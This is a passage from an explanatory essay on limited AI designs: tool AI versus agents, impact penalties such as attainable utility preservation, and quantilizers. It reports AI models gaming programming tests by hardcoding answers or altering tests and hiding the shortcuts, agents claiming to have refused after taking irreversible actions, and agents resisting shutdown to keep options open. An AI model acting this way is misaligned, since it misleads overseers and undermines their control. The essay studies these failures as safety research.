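$$\max_{x \in \text{agents}} U(x) \ge \max_{x \in \text{tools}} U(x)$$

Gwern grants that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and that it must look far enough ahead to benefit from exploration. The proof also allows the agent to do no better than a tool AI, so the argument needs evidence that acting makes a system better at understanding things.

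The essay draws this evidence from nearly every part of machine learning. Neural networks do better when they can focus on parts of an input and spend longer on hard cases. Algorithms that pick their own training examples learn faster, and programs can search for better network designs than people produce by hand.

A system that chooses its own data can need far fewer examples than one that learns from random data. For example, a system might have to find the dose, between 0 and 1 milligram, at which a drug starts to kill cells. If it learns from tests at random doses, it needs about a thousand of them to locate the threshold to within a thousandth of a milligram. If it chooses the doses, it can always test the middle of the remaining range, and ten tests are enough because each one halves the range. In favourable cases like this, the number of examples needed to reduce the error to ε is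 proportional to log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε.

Passive data sometimes contains almost nothing to learn from. A record of random movements by a robot arm would probably include no successful grips, whereas an agent can try a movement, see how close it came and improve. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned by predicting human moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself. Gwern thinks relying on human records can also make a tool dangerous, because experts avoid the worst mistakes, so the tool never learns how to respond to them.

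The economic argument concerns competitive insufficiency. Even when a tool gives good advice, firms that don't wait for a person to approve it beat firms that do. Most examples in the intelligence argument show only that an agent learns faster or from less data, although the argument appears to be about task insufficiency. With more data and time, a tool could often get the same result. Only the robot arm comes close to a task that a system cannot learn without acting.

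Gwern also uses "action" very broadly. Most of the actions in the essay happen inside a computer, such as a network giving some words more weight than others or AlphaGo playing itself, and the finished system could still give its answers to a person. Other actions, such as laboratory experiments, affect the outside world, but people could run these on a tool's advice, as Karnofsky suggested. This would be slower, which again matters mainly when competing with rivals.

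This reply helps with the tool's usefulness but not its safety, because a tool that learned to choose its own computations could still be dangerous. Nick Bostrom, whom Gwern quotes, warned that software clever enough to manage its own search might produce a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt it.

### The defence of tools

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned the picture of advanced AI as a single mind with goals. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes an alternative called Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. Workshop slides titled *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019) summarize his argument that AI can automate the many separate tasks of AI research and development, as it does other tasks. This would speed up the creation of further systems until together they could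 provide any service people wanted, including the development of new services. The collection as a whole would be general without any single system having to be. Drexler still expected people to build agents, which he described in a talk (*Reframing Superintelligence*, EA Global, 2018) as useful products that are not central to the picture.

CAIS offers a way around Gwern's proof, which compares the best single agent with the best single tool. A collection of services can include some that act, each within a narrow job, while people decide how to combine them. CAIS also drops the assumption that AI can improve rapidly only if one system has the goal of improving itself. But a customer who wants an AI to make as much money as possible, by any method and without supervision, has a reason to prefer one open-ended agent. In 2023 Drexler wrote that his model described the actual development of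 AI quite well, although language models had turned out very differently from anything he had anticipated.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied to Gwern when GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, was current. He agreed that people would build useful agents and did not insist that a person approve every step. He argued that the best way to turn computing power into intelligence is to train a system to predict a large, fixed body of data. By his account, prediction used 99.9 per cent of the computation that went into GPT-3.5, and a light "adapter" then turned the predictor into a chatbot. Agents might therefore get most of their intelligence from a very large model that is not an agent.

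Developers have since put far more computation into reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for what it does, so Barak's percentage is out of date. His argument also weakens the case that tools are safe, because if the adapter is light, anyone who gets hold of the predictor can easily turn it into an agent. Even a pure predictor may have some agency. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after being trained only to predict text.

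Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, and his colleagues tried to design a predictor without this problem in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" has two parts. One proposes theories T that would explain the available data D, and estimates how probable each theory is. The other answers a question x by averaging over the theories:

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_{T} P(y \mid x, T)\, P(T \mid D)$$

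Suppose a theory with a 90 per cent probability implies that a new drug is harmless, and another with a 10 per cent probability implies that it is lethal. The system would report a 10 per cent chance of death instead of relying only on the likelier theory. It also treats what people have written as evidence to be explained, whereas an ordinary language model learns to continue the text as its writer might have.

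Bengio and his colleagues suggest using the Scientist AI to help scientists and to guard against other AI systems. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and a separate rule would block the action if that probability was too high. This use does not require the tool to outperform agents, so it partly avoids Gwern's economic argument, although each check still takes time. But the estimate requires a sum over every possible theory, which no computer can complete, so a real system would have to approximate it. Yudkowsky's question about how a planner searches without trying every plan also applies to theories. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the design.

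Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defend a looser idea of AI as a tool. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that people can remain in control of AI without technical breakthroughs or drastic policies, as they have with electricity and the internet. But they agree with Gwern that requiring a person to approve every action usually removes most of the benefit of automation, so the person either approves actions without really reviewing them or loses out to a less safe competitor.

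In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor prefer forms of control that take less of people's time, such as audits, automatic shut-offs, monitoring that alerts a person only when something looks wrong, and limits on what each system can access. They also dispute that competition always favours recklessness. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was more cautious and did well, while Cruise lost its licence after a more aggressive rollout and fell behind. Their essay leaves out military AI, where Gwern finds some of the strongest pressure to remove people from decisions. It also rejects the idea of a superintelligence that far outstrips people working with AI, the kind of system Yudkowsky and Armstrong had in mind.

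They doubt that AI will do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. This matters for tool AI because tools can affect the world only through the people they advise. They give little weight to persuasion experiments in which people only give a small bonus to charity, since people often donate willingly.

### From chat to agents

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it was much like Karnofsky's tool, since it displayed text and left people to decide what to do with it. In 2025 the leading companies began to promote systems that act. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just tools?* collects some of their announcements. In January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. Microsoft built its developer conference around the "age of AI agents", and xAI introduced its Grok 3 model in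 similar terms. Google announced agents that could watch a person do a task once and then plan similar tasks. Because the companies were promoting their own products, these announcements are better evidence of what they expected to sell than of how much customers let the agents do on their own.

The agents' abilities did grow quickly. The evaluation organisation METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. A correction in March 2026 cut the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. These systems still failed half the time on tasks of that length. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this sort of gap between capability and reliability as a major barrier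 to useful agents.

Gwern was right that companies would move toward agents. They built them once they could make them work reasonably well, and said that customers wanted them. As Karnofsky argued, programmers can separate the calculation from the action, since the same model can often run as a chatbot or as an agent. But this has made it easy for companies to switch from one to the other, and tools have not remained the default as he expected.

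The change in products is weaker evidence for the intelligence argument, because no company has put the same effort into a comparable model that learned without taking actions. It also does not show that tools fail at important tasks. Customers may prefer an agent because it saves them an hour of work they could have done with a chatbot's help.

Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a tool to mislead its user, because a tool would have no goals. The behaviour of Claude 3.7 Sonnet provides some evidence on this question. Anthropic reported that the model sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers or altering the tests instead of solving the general problem. Some users said that it also hid these shortcuts in other files. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, training had rewarded models for cheating in ways they could get away with. The users' reports are anecdotal, and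 the model was working as an agent when Anthropic observed the behaviour. But a chatbot trained in the same way could put the same shortcuts in the code it displays, and a programmer who only checked whether the tests passed would approve them.

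## Low-impact agents, which are penalised for side effects

A low-impact agent acts without waiting for a person, so it avoids the delays that make tools uncompetitive. Its designers try to limit the damage it does by penalising it whenever it changes the world more than they want.

### One penalty instead of many prohibitions

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, begin with goals that are harmless in a weak system and dangerous in a powerful one. A powerful AI told to filter spam could succeed by shutting down the internet, and one told to cure a patient's cancer could kill her, which would destroy the cancer cells too. Designers could add prohibitions, but they would need more of them as the system grew more capable. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest a single general penalty instead:

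$$U = u - \mu R$$

Here u is the AI's score on its task, R is the size of its impact, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. The score u has an upper limit, so that no amount of success could outweigh an enormous impact.

Armstrong and Levinstein measure an AI's impact by comparing the world with one in which the AI never came on. To make staying off a real possibility, designers might send the signal that starts the AI through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it. They then list billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The impact measure, R, is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that an AI could not gain much power without disturbing some of them.

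Measuring impact with probabilities also avoids penalising an AI for accidents that nobody could foresee. If an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, and his mood then decides a very close election, the effect is large but the AI could not have predicted it, so serving the apricots should not count as high impact.

Armstrong and Levinstein ran no experiments, and nobody could compute a penalty over billions of facts about the real world. Later researchers looked for measures of impact that a program could calculate in a small simulated world.

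### Relative reachability

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind, measures an agent's impact by what it can no longer bring about. A ban on irreversible actions would stop an agent from needlessly breaking a vase as it crosses a room, but it would also stop the agent from breaking the eggs it needs for an omelette. A penalty allows the omelette if the reward for it is high enough.

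A state is a complete description of the agent's world at one moment. Let ρ(x, y) be the reachability of state y from state x, which is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and in between if it needs some time. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states:

$$d(s, s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \max\big(\rho(s', x) - \rho(s, x),\, 0\big)$$

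Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, and |S| is the number of states. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, would impose the full penalty for one broken vase and no further penalty for breaking another 99.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the measures in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, the agent earned 50 points for reaching a goal behind a box and lost a point for each move. To take the shortest path, the agent had to push the box into a corner, where it could not get it out again. To take a slightly longer path, it had to push the box to the side, where it could still move it. Agents with no penalty or with the simpler measure pushed the box into the corner. Agents with the relative reachability penalty took the longer path almost every time.

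The researchers chose the penalty's weight separately for each world, trying eight values between 0.1 and 300 and keeping the one that did best on a hidden score that measured what they really wanted. Designers of a powerful system would have no such score for harms they had failed to think of. The exact measure also compares every pair of states, which is impractical in anything much larger than a gridworld.

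### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced the list of states with a list of goals. They assumed that designers would make mistakes in the reward and correct them later, but a correction doesn't help if the agent has already wrecked the factory. Such damage makes almost any goal harder to achieve, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue a few arbitrary goals will probably also preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has specified it.

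In attainable utility preservation, or AUP, the agent maximises

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \right|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where

- s is the current state and a is the action the agent is considering;
- R(s, a) is the reward the designers specified for the task;
- N is the number of auxiliary goals, which the agent doesn't pursue but uses to measure its impact;
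- Q_i(s, a) is the total score the agent could get on auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later points counting slightly less;
- ∅ is the action of doing nothing;
- λ is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and doing nothing would leave 10 points attainable on each. Pushing a crate into a corner reduces the points attainable on one goal to 4 and doesn't affect the other. The change is 6 out of a total of 20, or 0.3. Multiplying this by a λ of 0.67 gives a penalty of about 0.2 points of reward.

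The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. An agent can't achieve any goal once it is switched off, so avoiding an imminent shutdown increases what it can attain. A measure that counted only losses would not penalise this. Penalising gains should also discourage an agent from gathering money, computers or influence, since these would help with nearly any goal.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, four of them from earlier research. Each had one side effect to avoid, such as pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing person or disabling an off-switch. The agent received 1 point for completing its task and a hidden penalty of 2 points for causing the side effect. The researchers used 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals and set λ to 0.67. An AUP agent that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its world passed all five tests, and one that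 learned by trial and error failed only the off-switch test. An agent without the AUP penalty failed three. In the crate world, as few as five random goals were enough.

These experiments also showed what happens when the penalty is too strict. Reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer attain anything on any auxiliary goal. The fraction in the formula was therefore 1, and the reward for finishing was 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, this reward was negative and the agent never finished. When λ was very small, the agent in the crate world began to cause side effects again. The safe range for λ therefore had a known upper limit of 1.

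### SafeLife

Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley introduced a harder test in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), and thought both measures needed more research before they would work in large, changing worlds. SafeLife is a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. It has billions of states, and an agent can disrupt a moving pattern just by walking up to it.

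Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried AUP in SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. Random goals would have been too hard to learn, so they let the agent wander for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress what it saw into a single number. Raising that number became the only auxiliary goal. The agent spent a million steps learning to do so, then 3.9 million learning the actual task with the penalty, while the penalty's weight, λ, rose from 0.001 to 0.1. They scored side effects by how far the game's green patterns ended up from where they would have been without the agent, and compared the results with those of an ordinary agent trained with the same algorithm on the task reward alone.

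| Task | Side effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's | Reward, compared with the ordinary agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells in marked areas | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build grey cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Build grey cells while new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

On two of the four tasks, the penalised agent did less damage and scored higher. This is evidence against the dilemma's first premise, that tightening a restriction lowers usefulness and harm together. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide the agent usefully while it was learning. But they accept that avoiding side effects may always lower the score of an agent that has found the best possible strategy, since no penalty could raise it. The dilemma is mainly about very capable systems, which would be closer to that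 case.

As the critics would expect, a stricter penalty made the agent more cautious with λ at 0.5, and at higher values the agent stopped moving. A cruder penalty, for any difference from the starting state, protected the green patterns better than AUP on two of the tasks, but the agent earned less reward. In the world with random new cells, it usually earned none.

### After SafeLife

Researchers have still not agreed on a general measure of impact. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, found unsolved problems in choosing the baseline, measure and penalty weight. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, called a formal definition elusive. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes an extension of attainable utility preservation (AUP) among five objectives for an agent that accepts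 correction. It ranks low impact above the task, so no task reward can make up for extra impact.

Developers of agents built on language models have mostly tried the narrower approach of blocking particular actions that are hard to undo. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces this work back to the penalties for making states unreachable and describes several such guards. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), researchers falsely accused AI agents of mistakes, and the agents often damaged correct work in response. A gate that held back deletions and rollbacks until the agent cited evidence, or the user confirmed a second time, cut this damage by about 72 per cent. The timing of such checks matters, because some agents in the *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. These guards work for operations that people can list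 beforehand, whereas Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a measure that would also catch the ones nobody had thought of.

### Important changes are large impacts

The safety-capability dilemma applies to low-impact agents almost by definition. Eradicating a disease would change populations, economies and politics for centuries, and so would a disaster. A penalty based only on the size of a change would therefore rule out the cure if it were strict enough to rule out the disaster. A pivotal act would be an even clearer case, since its purpose is to alter the course of history.

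Armstrong and Levinstein raised a stronger version of this objection themselves. If people can see that an AI has done anything at all, the news might influence AI research, economic policy or even philosophy. Any visible action could then count as a large impact, and no value of μ would be safe, because the AI would either do nothing or change a great deal.

A small example shows when a safe window exists. An agent can choose between a mild plan that gains 1 point with an impact of 0.2, an ambitious plan that gains 10 points with an impact of 5, and doing nothing, which scores 0. It picks the option with the highest value of gain minus λ times impact.

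| λ | Mild plan: 1 − 0.2λ | Ambitious plan: 10 − 5λ | Nothing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 5 | 0 | Ambitious |
| 3 | 0.4 | −5 | 0 | Mild |
| 6 | −0.2 | −20 | 0 | Nothing |

The two plans tie when 10 − 5λ = 1 − 0.2λ, which gives λ = 9/4.8 = 1.875. The agent picks the ambitious plan when λ is below 1.875, picks the mild one when λ is between 1.875 and 5, and does nothing when λ is above 5. If the ambitious plan is too dangerous and a gain of 1 is enough, λ needs to be between 1.875 and 5.

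This window exists only because the mild plan gains more per unit of impact, 5 points against the ambitious plan's 2. If the mild plan had an impact of 0.6 instead of 0.2, it would gain only 1.67 points per unit. The agent would then pick the ambitious plan at any λ below 2 and do nothing above it, so no λ would make it choose the mild plan. The window also disappears if people need a gain of 5, since only the ambitious plan provides that much. The objection is that in the cases that matter most, either the mild plan gains less per unit of impact than the ambitious one, or it gains too little to meet people's needs.

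Armstrong and Levinstein's upper limit on the task score helps with overambitious plans. If the designers cap the gain at 1, the ambitious plan scores 1 − 5λ, which is always worse than the mild plan's 1 − 0.2λ, so the agent picks the mild plan at any λ between 0 and 5. But the cap doesn't make the mild plan achieve any more.

Changing λ also can't teach the agent which impacts are bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant, with a reward for output and a penalty for the mass of waste. It might choose a reaction that makes a little toxic waste over one that makes a lot of harmless oxygen. A high λ shuts the plant down, and a low one leaves the risk of a toxic release. Designers could adjust the measure to reflect what people value, as AUP's choice of auxiliary goals allows, but the penalty was meant to let them avoid specifying human values.

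### Relaxing the penalty slowly

Turner and colleagues suggested a practical way to set λ. Designers start with a value so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. They don't need to know the value at which the agent becomes dangerous, as long as they stop lowering λ before they reach it.

Armstrong and Levinstein doubted that this was safe. Designers might take a million small steps without seeing the agent act, and the next step might go past the safe range into dangerous behaviour. In the three-plan example, designers who start at 10 and lower λ by 4.5 each time go from 5.5 to 1, and the agent jumps from doing nothing to the ambitious plan. If they halve λ each time instead, they land inside the window, because its upper end is more than twice its lower end. With a real system, though, they wouldn't know how wide the window was.

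As λ falls, the agent's first choice is the plan with the most gain per unit of measured impact. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, prove a general version of this for a descendant of AUP meant for language-model agents. If b is the baseline action, U(a) the value of action a and Δ(a) its penalty, the agent always takes the baseline once λ reaches

$$\lambda^{*} = \max_{a \neq b} \frac{U(a) - U(b)}{\Delta(a)}$$

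or zero, if that is larger. In the three-plan example this gives 5. The formula also shows how a slow start can fail. Suppose the measure misses most of the harm in a disastrous plan and gives it an impact of 0.1 for a gain of 10. That plan gains 100 points per unit of impact, so the agent would adopt it as soon as λ dropped below 100, long before it considered the mild plan. Relaxing the penalty slowly therefore protects people only if the measure is good.

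Overman and Bayati replaced AUP's auxiliary goals with scores from weaker AI systems, which rate how far each action departs from a cautious default. Their program raises λ after a harmful action and lowers it after a safe one, so that the long-run rate of harm settles at a level the user chooses. They tested it on text adventure games in which other researchers had labelled the unethical choices. In one game, an agent with no penalty made unethical choices 21.5 per cent of the time and earned a reward of 54. With a target of 15 per cent, the rate fell to 12.7 per cent and the reward stayed about the same, at 55.5. With a target of 5 per cent, the rate fell to 6.2 per cent, but the reward dropped to 39.5, not much more than the 35 the agent earned by always choosing the most ethical option. In a separate coding test, stricter targets always led to fewer solved problems.

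This method finds a suitable λ automatically, but only by letting some harm happen and reacting to it. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is less suited to very rare catastrophes, the kind of harm the dilemma is about.

### Choosing or exempting the task

Another reply is to give low-impact agents only jobs that require little change to the world, like filtering one person's spam. Many useful jobs are like this, so the reply works if people want ordinary help from AI, but not if they need a pivotal act.

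Armstrong and Levinstein argue that people usually know the good they want much more clearly than the harms they fear. They also looked for ways to permit one large, intended effect while penalising everything else. One way is to leave the AI's message to its users out of the impact calculation. The AI would then have no reason to influence the world in any other way, but the message itself could still be dangerous, which is the same problem that oracles have.

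A more careful version exempts a result, rather than a message, from the penalty. Suppose people will buy one of a thousand stocks and announce it if their stock beats all the others. A random pick would succeed one time in a thousand. The designers ask the AI to keep the world close to the one in which a random pick succeeded. The AI can then make success far more likely, but is supposed to change nothing else.

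Their most ambitious example is using a laser to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. A single low-impact AI would not help, because saving the planet is a huge impact. So the designers build two, Alice and Bob. Alice works out the horizontal aim and is built to optimise only for worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the laser misses for lack of a vertical aim, so her answer has little impact and she gives it. Bob does the same with the vertical aim, and the laser hits the asteroid. The method fails if the two are robots that can see each other, since each would be assuming the other was off while seeing that it was on.

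This answers the claim that low-impact agents can never achieve anything important. But it works only if people already know that aiming a laser correctly would solve the problem and can split the answer into harmless halves.

### Baselines and accumulation

Every measure of impact compares the world with a baseline, and each obvious choice of baseline fails in some cases. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalised for changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues showed this with a conveyor belt carrying sushi to a customer. Agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty took the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would be irreversible.

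If the penalty is measured against what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to undo its good work, even if that means putting someone it rescued back in danger. In another gridworld, the agent earned 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before the vase fell and broke. With most versions of the penalty, it collected the points and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

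Turner and colleagues avoided this with a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the agent has rescued the vase, the baseline includes the intact vase, so putting it back would incur a penalty. But sometimes people want an agent to undo things. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the wind would blow in and break a vase, the agent is penalised when it opens the door and gets no credit for closing it. Doing nothing can also be harmful. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, so the agent would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car.

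Impacts can also add up. In the three-plan example with λ at 3, the mild plan is worth 0.4 points after the penalty, so the agent will carry out as many plans like it as it can find. If their impacts add, 25 of them change the world as much as the ambitious plan, and gain 25 points before the penalty instead of 10. This weakens the claim that important changes need a large impact at any one time, but it also means that a penalty can make each plan safe without making them all safe together.

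The same can happen with many AIs that each have little impact. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making every AI indifferent to whether the others exist, much as Alice ignores the worlds in which Bob is on. They call this a patch for one problem and would prefer a proof that no other problems remain. Their reason is that people stop patching when they run out of objections, and the design may still be unsafe at that point.

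## Quantilizers, which optimise only so far

A low-impact agent still searches as hard as it can for the plan with the highest score, which includes a penalty for impact. If the impact measure has a flaw, a powerful search will probably exploit it. A quantilizer is instead designed to limit the search itself.

### From satisficing to quantilizing

Arbital's page *Mild optimization* illustrates the aim with an AI whose user wants it to paint one car pink and then stop. Capping the AI's score doesn't guarantee that it will stop. Suppose it earns 1 point if at least one car is pink and nothing otherwise. A plan that works with probability 0.9999 still has a higher expected score than one that works with probability 0.999, so the AI has a reason to go on painting cars in case something goes wrong with the first.

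Designers could instead let the AI accept any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of success, a rule known as satisficing. The AI may then choose a modest plan, but nothing steers it away from an extreme one that also meets the threshold, such as building a second AI that paints as many cars as it can.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed quantilizers in a 2016 paper. They pick at random from the higher-scoring part of a base distribution, so an action's chance of being picked depends on how often people would take it as well as how well it scores. MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement of her work, describes an AI that has to cure cancer and could lower cancer rates by spreading another fatal illness. People almost never do such things, so the plan would be very rare in the base distribution and the AI would be unlikely to pick it. The AI would be unlikely to hand the job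 to a maximiser for the same reason.

### The cap on every action

Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution, and U(a) its proxy reward, the measurable score that stands in for what the designers want. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by U and works down from the top until their base probabilities add up to q. It then picks one of these actions, keeping their relative probabilities:

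$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} D(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If an action straddles the cut-off, only the part of its probability above the cut-off counts. With q = 1, the system imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it picks the highest-scoring action that people have any chance of taking.

The definition guarantees that no action becomes more than 1/q times likelier than it was in the base distribution. Now let C(a) be the hidden cost of action a, the harm that the proxy reward doesn't register, and let k be its average over the base distribution. If no hidden cost is negative, then

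$$\sum_a Q(a)\,C(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,C(a) = \frac{k}{q}$$

The true value of an action is its proxy reward minus its hidden cost, so

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{true value}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_Q[U] - \frac{k}{q}$$

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore causes at most ten times the expected hidden harm of imitation, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times. Designers need to know only that actions drawn from the base distribution cause little hidden harm on average, not which actions cause it.

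A quantilizer earns at least as much proxy reward as any other strategy under the same cap, because it gives the best-scoring actions all the probability the cap allows. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, warns that some similar methods lack the protection the cap provides. For example, a designer might add a bonus for resembling human behaviour to the proxy reward and have the AI pick the action with the highest total. The AI would then always take that action, which people might hardly ever take and which could have any amount of hidden cost.

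An invented trading program shows the effect of the choice of q. Its base distribution comes from human traders, who make a profit of 1 on 60 per cent of their trades, 2 on 25 per cent, 4 on 10 per cent and 6 on 4.9 per cent. In the remaining 0.1 per cent they manipulate the market, which brings in 50 but causes 100 in damage that is not counted in the program's score.

| q | Chance of manipulation | Expected profit | Expected hidden cost | Expected true value |
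|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.1% | 1.84 | 0.1 | 1.74 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 5.44 | 1 | 4.44 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 10.4 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 50 | 100 | −50 |

The hidden cost equals k/q in every row, because the only harmful action is also the highest-scoring one. At q = 0.1 the program does better than both the human traders and the maximiser in the last row. This example has a safe window, and the trade-off within it is gradual.

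The window exists only if some honest trades score well. If every profitable trade were a manipulation, no value of q would help, and the problem would be the proxy. Designers can sometimes make sure a good option is available. For an AI that has to make one paperclip, they could cap the reward at one and leave steel and simple machinery within its reach. They would then know that a harmless way to succeed exists, and the quantilizer would probably have many similar ones to pick from.

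### When hidden effects can be good

The proof assumes that hidden costs are never negative. A negative hidden cost is a hidden benefit, something valuable that the proxy reward misses. If no action has a hidden benefit larger than c, Carey shows that the guarantee weakens to

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \Big(\frac{1}{q} - 1\Big)c$$

At q = 0.01 the extra term is 99 times c. If hidden benefits have no limit, the quantilizer has no guarantee at all.

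Suppose people choose two kinds of action equally often, and the first kind scores slightly better on the proxy. Each action of the first kind does a million units of hidden harm, and each of the second does a million units of hidden good. These cancel out in the base distribution, so k is zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 chooses only the first kind, so it does a million units of harm every time. If the hidden harm and good were each a billion units, it would do a billion units of harm and k would still be zero.

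Carey proves that when hidden effects are unlimited in both directions, every strategy except exact imitation of the base distribution is open to this kind of loss. Exact imitation keeps its guarantee because its expected true value is the average proxy reward of the base distribution minus k. Carey also considers the case where hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits are not. The best guarantee then always comes from either full optimisation or exact imitation, never from a quantilizer in between.

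So the same design can yield a gradual trade-off or a sharp dichotomy, depending on what we assume about effects that nobody has measured. A one-sided assumption is reasonable for a narrow task, such as a game in which the designers dislike a certain trick. It's much harder to defend for an AI that acts freely in the world, because ordinary actions can have enormous consequences, good and bad, many years later. Taylor acknowledged that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

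Losing the guarantee doesn't mean disaster is likely. The theorem is about the worst case, in which the hidden harms are among the high-scoring actions and the hidden benefits among the low-scoring ones. If the long-run consequences are unrelated to the proxy reward, a quantilizer should do about as well as imitation on them. But a proxy that leaves out something people care about may well favour actions that sacrifice it.

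### How rare success can be

Suppose that one base action in 1,000 would succeed at a task and one in a billion would cause a catastrophe. With q = 0.001 and a proxy that ranks the successes first, the quantilizer succeeds every time, and the chance of catastrophe is at most 1,000 times one in a billion, or one in a million. But if successes are also one in a billion, the designers need a q of one in a billion to succeed as reliably, and the bound on the chance of catastrophe rises to 1, so it no longer limits the risk.

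In general, let s be the share of base actions that succeed, p the share that are catastrophic, and h* the greatest risk that people would accept. Reliable success requires q to be no larger than s. The bound stays below h* only if q is at least p/h*. So the theorem guarantees a safe window whenever

$$\frac{p}{h^{*}} \le s$$

With p at one in a billion and h* at one in 10,000, the window covers any task that people would accomplish at least once in 100,000 attempts. If h* is instead set at Yudkowsky's limit of about a half, the window extends to tasks that people would accomplish once in 500 million attempts.

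The arithmetic is the same as for oracles, with q = 2⁻ⁿ in place of an n-bit answer. A q of 0.001 corresponds to about 10 bits, and a q of one in a billion to about 30.

The objection to limited designs then depends on how small s is. If pivotal acts are as far beyond people as Yudkowsky thinks, s is tiny for them, but if people lack only the time or money, s might be large enough for a quantilizer to help. Arbital's *Mild optimization* raises the same worry about the long run, that a quantilizer would fall short of a good future if one is very improbable as things stand.

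### Long tasks

An AI usually has to take many steps, and the cap applies separately to each. Ten steps at q = 0.1 can make a given sequence of actions 10¹⁰, or 10 billion, times likelier. Designers can avoid this by ranking whole sequences instead of single steps, since a quantilizer that picks from the top tenth of complete ten-step plans makes no plan more than ten times likelier.

Quantilizing each choice separately and quantilizing the whole sequence of choices give different policies, even for two steps. Suppose an agent names two numbers between 0 and 1 and earns their sum, all numbers are equally likely in the base distribution, and q = 1/8. If the agent quantilizes each choice separately, both numbers always exceed 0.875, and every such pair becomes 64 times as likely as under the base distribution. If it quantilizes the pair, it picks from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5,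 and each becomes only eight times as likely.

Ranking whole plans is safer but gives up most of the advantage, because a single factor of ten makes little difference over a long task. Quantilizing step by step is acceptable if hidden harms simply add up across steps, since the total is at most 1/q times what the base distribution would cause. But harm can also come from a combination of steps. For example, suppose an AI buys or sells one share each minute, with both equally likely in the base distribution. A computer elsewhere records a 1 for every sale and a 0 for every purchase, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. If the AI's trades matched the source code of a hostile AI, the computer would run that hostile AI, although no single trade was more than twice as likely as in the base distribution. A quantilizer has no reason to aim for this sequence, but a safety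 check applied to one trade at a time would not catch it.

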